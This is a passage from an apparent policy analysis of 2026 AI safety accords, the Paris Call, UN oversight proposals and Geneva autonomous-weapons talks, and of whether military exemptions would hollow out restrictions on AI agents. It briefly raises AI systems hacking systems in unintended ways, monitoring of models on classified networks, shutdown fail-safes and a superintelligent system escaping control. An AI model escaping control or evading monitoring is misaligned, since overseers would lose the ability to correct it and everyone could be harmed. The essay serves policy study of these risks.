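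The Accord's wording would leave the Pentagon plenty of room even if Congress made it law, a step the signatories accept may eventually make sense. Under the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), companies are to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This restricts accidents but not the tasks a customer chooses, so an agent could still break into a foreign network on a commander's orders.

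The promise to monitor models "during training and deployment" is more of a problem for military work, because it also covers models deployed on secret networks. Anthropic could not see the risk scores its own software recorded on Claude Gov. An auditor would need a security clearance and the Pentagon's permission to see them. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that the companies are to hire auditors by December 31 and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards may or may not cover classified deployments.

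Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments included France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

The declaration covers misuse of frontier models, growing autonomy and loss of control, all of which could arise in a military headquarters. It does not mention or exempt armed forces. Its closest equivalent to a restriction on agents is the developers' promise of fail-safe mechanisms that shut down model operations "within their control". Mistral's models for the French armed forces run on France's own infrastructure, so Mistral could probably keep this promise without being able to shut down any military system. The signatories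 also commit to safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize. For a military system, that authority might well be the defense ministry that uses it.

The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it gives a military little to seek an exemption from. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was too weak.

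Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more ambitious request, for a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Governments have not written the framework yet, so it could still include military agents. Past experience is not encouraging. In 2023 Guterres asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, but by 2026 they had only agreed to start drafting one.

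They decided this in Geneva on November 21, at a conference on the treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write the rules and that governments did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

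Despite that outcome, the delegates have an agreed report to work from. An expert group adopted it by consensus on September 4, after three years of work under its latest mandate, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The Dutch foreign minister said 128 states supported it, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft.

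These are the only talks of the four that deal with military AI directly, and they deal with weapons. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The system has to do all three, so an agent that proposes a target list for an officer to approve would fall outside the definition, as would one that plans a campaign. An agent that defends a network would also fall outside it because it has no weapon attached.

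A general-purpose model could still come under the Geneva rules as part of a weapon. If an OpenAI model passed a commander's orders to a swarm that then found and attacked targets by itself, the model and the swarm together would meet the draft definition. The rules would restrict that combination, but the army could still use the same model to plan, translate and search archives. A strong weapons treaty could therefore leave most military demand for general agents unaffected.

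### Would a military exemption empty the rule?

An exemption for armed forces could undo any of the four restrictions. If a law forbade fully autonomous agents but exempted the Pentagon, a developer could keep the same researchers working on them under a defense contract, using much the same methods. The company would then be ready to sell them to everyone as soon as the law changed.

The wording of an exemption can keep a company from avoiding civilian rules by finding one military customer. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a system also sold to hospitals and banks stays within the Act. But a version built only for an army is exempt, and France is already having Mistral adapt its models for defense.

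Defenders of a narrow exemption can reply that the alternative is often no rule at all, because the states with the most capable agents might refuse to join without an exemption. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good precedent. It lets each member keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes such as testing gas masks. Members have to declare the facility that makes them, and international inspectors visit it. One tonne is too little to be useful in a war, and the inspections help keep members within that limit.

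Nuclear law has a less careful exemption. The standard inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for use in a submarine reactor. This purpose is also narrow, but inspectors can no longer monitor the material once the state invokes the exemption. Arms-control experts have worried for decades that a government could use the exemption to hide material for a bomb.

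An exemption for military agents could follow the chemical model. It might cover only the defense of a military's own networks, cap the computing power used for that defense, and require sealed logs of what the agents did. Within one country, inspectors with security clearances could read the logs, as they already read other secrets. Letting a rival country's inspectors read them would be much harder, so those inspectors might have to settle for checking that the seals were intact and the computing power was under the cap.

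The harm from a military exemption depends on which rule it weakens. If a bank's agent must get approval before moving a customer's money, that rule still protects the customer when the military is exempt, so only the benefit of applying it to the military is lost. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that a single system could escape control and harm everyone. An exempt military program could produce that system as easily as a company could, and inspecting the logs afterwards would be too late. The case for a narrow exemption is therefore strong for approval rules and reasonable for limits on autonomous agents. An exemption from a superintelligence ban would still have to prevent armed forces from training such a model, so it would allow them very little that the ban would not.
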